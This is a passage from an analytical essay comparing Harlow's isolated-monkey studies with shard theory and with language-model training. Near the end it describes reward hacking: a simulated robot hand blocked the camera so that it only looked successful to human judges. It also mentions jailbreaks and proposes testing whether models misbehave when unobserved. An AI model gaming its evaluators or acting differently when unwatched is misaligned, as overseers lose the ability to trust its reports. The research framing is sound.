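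### Evidence on both sides

The motherless mothers are evidence against the view that good innate drives are enough. As far as anyone knows, these females had normal genes and brains that could experience reward, yet most of them ignored or abused their first infants. Whatever evolution contributes to good mothering in rhesus females doesn't work reliably unless they have had some company early in life.

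The infant therapists are just as awkward for anyone who thinks that good social behavior takes a long and careful upbringing. After six months in a chamber, the isolates began to play with their therapists within two weeks. At three two-hour sessions a week, that is roughly

2 × 3 × 2 = 12 hours

of contact. Twelve hours with an infant seems too short to teach a monkey to value company from nothing, though it may be long enough to learn that a companion is safe and fun. The isolates improved for months afterward, and they may have seen or heard their therapists between sessions, so 12 hours is only how long it took them to start.

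Together, the two results fit a disposition that is inborn but needs company to work properly. They don't fit the view that values are entirely inborn or the view that they come entirely from others.

### What shard theory would predict

A group of alignment researchers put forward shard theory in 2022 to explain how simple inborn rewards could lead to complicated human values. The theory starts from three assumptions. The first is that most of the detailed wiring of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts out random. The second is that the brain learns by constantly predicting what will happen next. The third is that a fairly simple inborn system rewards certain events, which strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to them.

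The standard example is a baby that sips juice. The sugar triggers a reward, and the baby becomes more likely to reach for juice when it sees some. As it learns how the world works, it starts to turn around for juice it knows is behind it, and later to make plans for getting juice. By then it wants juice, not just the reward that juice used to trigger. Shard theorists call such a set of learned influences on decisions a shard, and expect it to act most strongly in situations like those in which it formed. They think people often do more for a child in front of them than for one far away because helping children has mostly been rewarding face to face.

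A monkey reared in isolation is a good test of shard theory because it has the inborn rewards but almost none of the usual experience. The predictions below are inferences from the theory, not claims that shard theorists have made about monkeys.

| Inferred prediction | Evidence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A monkey comes to want whatever has been rewarding | Infants became attached to cloth figures and towels | Good, if soft touch is rewarding |
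| Without rewarding company, it doesn't come to want company | Isolates avoided playmates, but infants that had never touched a monkey liked looking at one | Mixed |
| Rewarding company creates new wants, even late | Young isolates soon began to play, but adults improved less | Fairly good |
| New wants apply mainly in familiar situations | Motherless mothers improved with infants but not at mating | Good |
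| It doesn't fear threats until it has had a bad experience | Isolated infants avoided pictures of threatening monkeys | Poor, unless the fear is inborn |

The fourth prediction is the most interesting, because the theory would explain results that otherwise look odd. The adult isolate in New Mexico became sociable with an infant and then stopped all social behavior among strange adults. One would expect this if she had learned to want contact with infants in particular. But she was also among aggressive monkeys, and fear would explain the result just as well.

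The theory's main weakness here is that it doesn't specify which rewards are inborn. Milk is surely rewarding to a hungry infant, so a simple version predicts that infants should have become attached to the wire mother that fed them. A defender can reply that soft touch is more rewarding than milk. That may be true, but the theory can explain nearly any result if its defenders can choose the rewards after seeing the results.

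Mothering is harder for the theory to explain. In many mammals, hormonal changes around birth prepare a female to care for her first young at once, before she has ever been rewarded for it. One of the theory's originators has conceded that this counts against the version in which values come only from reward and prediction. The motherless mothers complicate the objection, because pregnancy and birth weren't enough to make most of them good mothers. Hormones may make a female ready to care for an infant, with her earlier experience determining whether she can tolerate one.

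An evolutionary psychologist has also criticized shard theory for treating the mind as too much of a blank slate, when genes clearly influence people's attitudes and preferences. Its defenders reply that they accept this influence and are only trying to explain how it works. One guesses that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait, including values.

### Why a language model is a poor match for an isolate

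The fourth premise of the argument is that AI training lacks social input. The institute itself describes three stages in training a language model. The model first learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. It then learns from dialogues people wrote to show how an assistant should answer. Finally, people rank its answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer.

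The premise that a language model learns without social input is false if social input means examples of how people treat each other. The training text includes far more examples of people comforting, teaching, insulting, forgiving and arguing with one another than any child will ever see. If social input instead means a partner who responds during learning, the premise is true of the first stage of training but not clearly true of the last, when people's judgments of the model's answers change how the model behaves.

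| | Isolated monkey | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited social drives | Yes | None known at the start of training |
| Examples of social behavior | None | An enormous number, mostly in writing |
| A partner that responds | None until release | Little at first, then human feedback |
| Need for touch and comfort | Strong | None known |
| Social skill after training or release | Very poor | Good in conversation |
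| Concern for others | Possibly present but hidden by fear | Uncertain, and hard to infer from skill |

An isolated monkey may want company but have little idea how to behave in it. A language model converses very skillfully, and the worry is whether anything like concern lies behind the skill. Evidence that isolation destroys social skill therefore doesn't support that worry. A better comparison might be a person who has learned exactly what a kind person would say but may not be kind.

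The monkeys in wire cages are a slightly closer match to a model trained on text, since they could observe others but not join in. But unlike a model, they had bodies that needed holding and a fear of strangers that only contact could reduce. A model's exposure to people is also very different, because predicting what people write next requires learning a good deal about what they think and feel.

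Developers now also train models for long periods on tasks such as programming, where the reward comes from solving the problem and often nobody else is involved. This is more like isolation than learning from text is, so the comparison may hold up better here. Since this training comes after the model has learned from human writing, the nearest parallel would be the monkeys isolated from six to twelve months of age, which did much better than those isolated from birth. An AI trained by reward alone, with no human text and no other agents, would be closer to Harlow's worst cases, and it would also lack the inherited drives that let his monkeys recover.

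In Sackett's electrified-floor experiment, isolates learned to join another monkey to escape a shock, but they didn't become sociable. Rewarding the behavior produced it without the wish for company. Something similar can happen when people train AI with their approval, because the AI may learn whatever earns approval, even if it isn't what they intended. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand being trained to grasp a ball instead learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it looked to the human judges as if it had succeeded.

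The monkey experiments only partly support the institute's complaint that alignment comes too late. Late experience helped young isolates a lot, so a change that starts late isn't necessarily superficial. But improvements in adults sometimes disappeared in a new setting. The institute points out that users can "jailbreak" language models, or trick them into ignoring their training. A jailbroken model is a little like an isolate that behaves well with its therapist and badly among strangers, although the causes are probably quite different.

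AI developers could test these ideas directly instead of relying on analogy. They can make identical copies of an untrained model, which primatologists can't do with monkeys, and train each copy differently. Some could learn from text in which people treat each other well, and others from text in which they often don't. Some could interact with responsive partners from the beginning, while others only read transcripts of the same conversations. All the copies would then go through the same final training, and the researchers would compare how they behaved in unfamiliar situations where bad behavior would benefit them and seemed unlikely to be noticed. If the copies that interacted with partners behaved better than those that only read the transcripts, that would be evidence that an AI needs early social interaction to learn to behave well.
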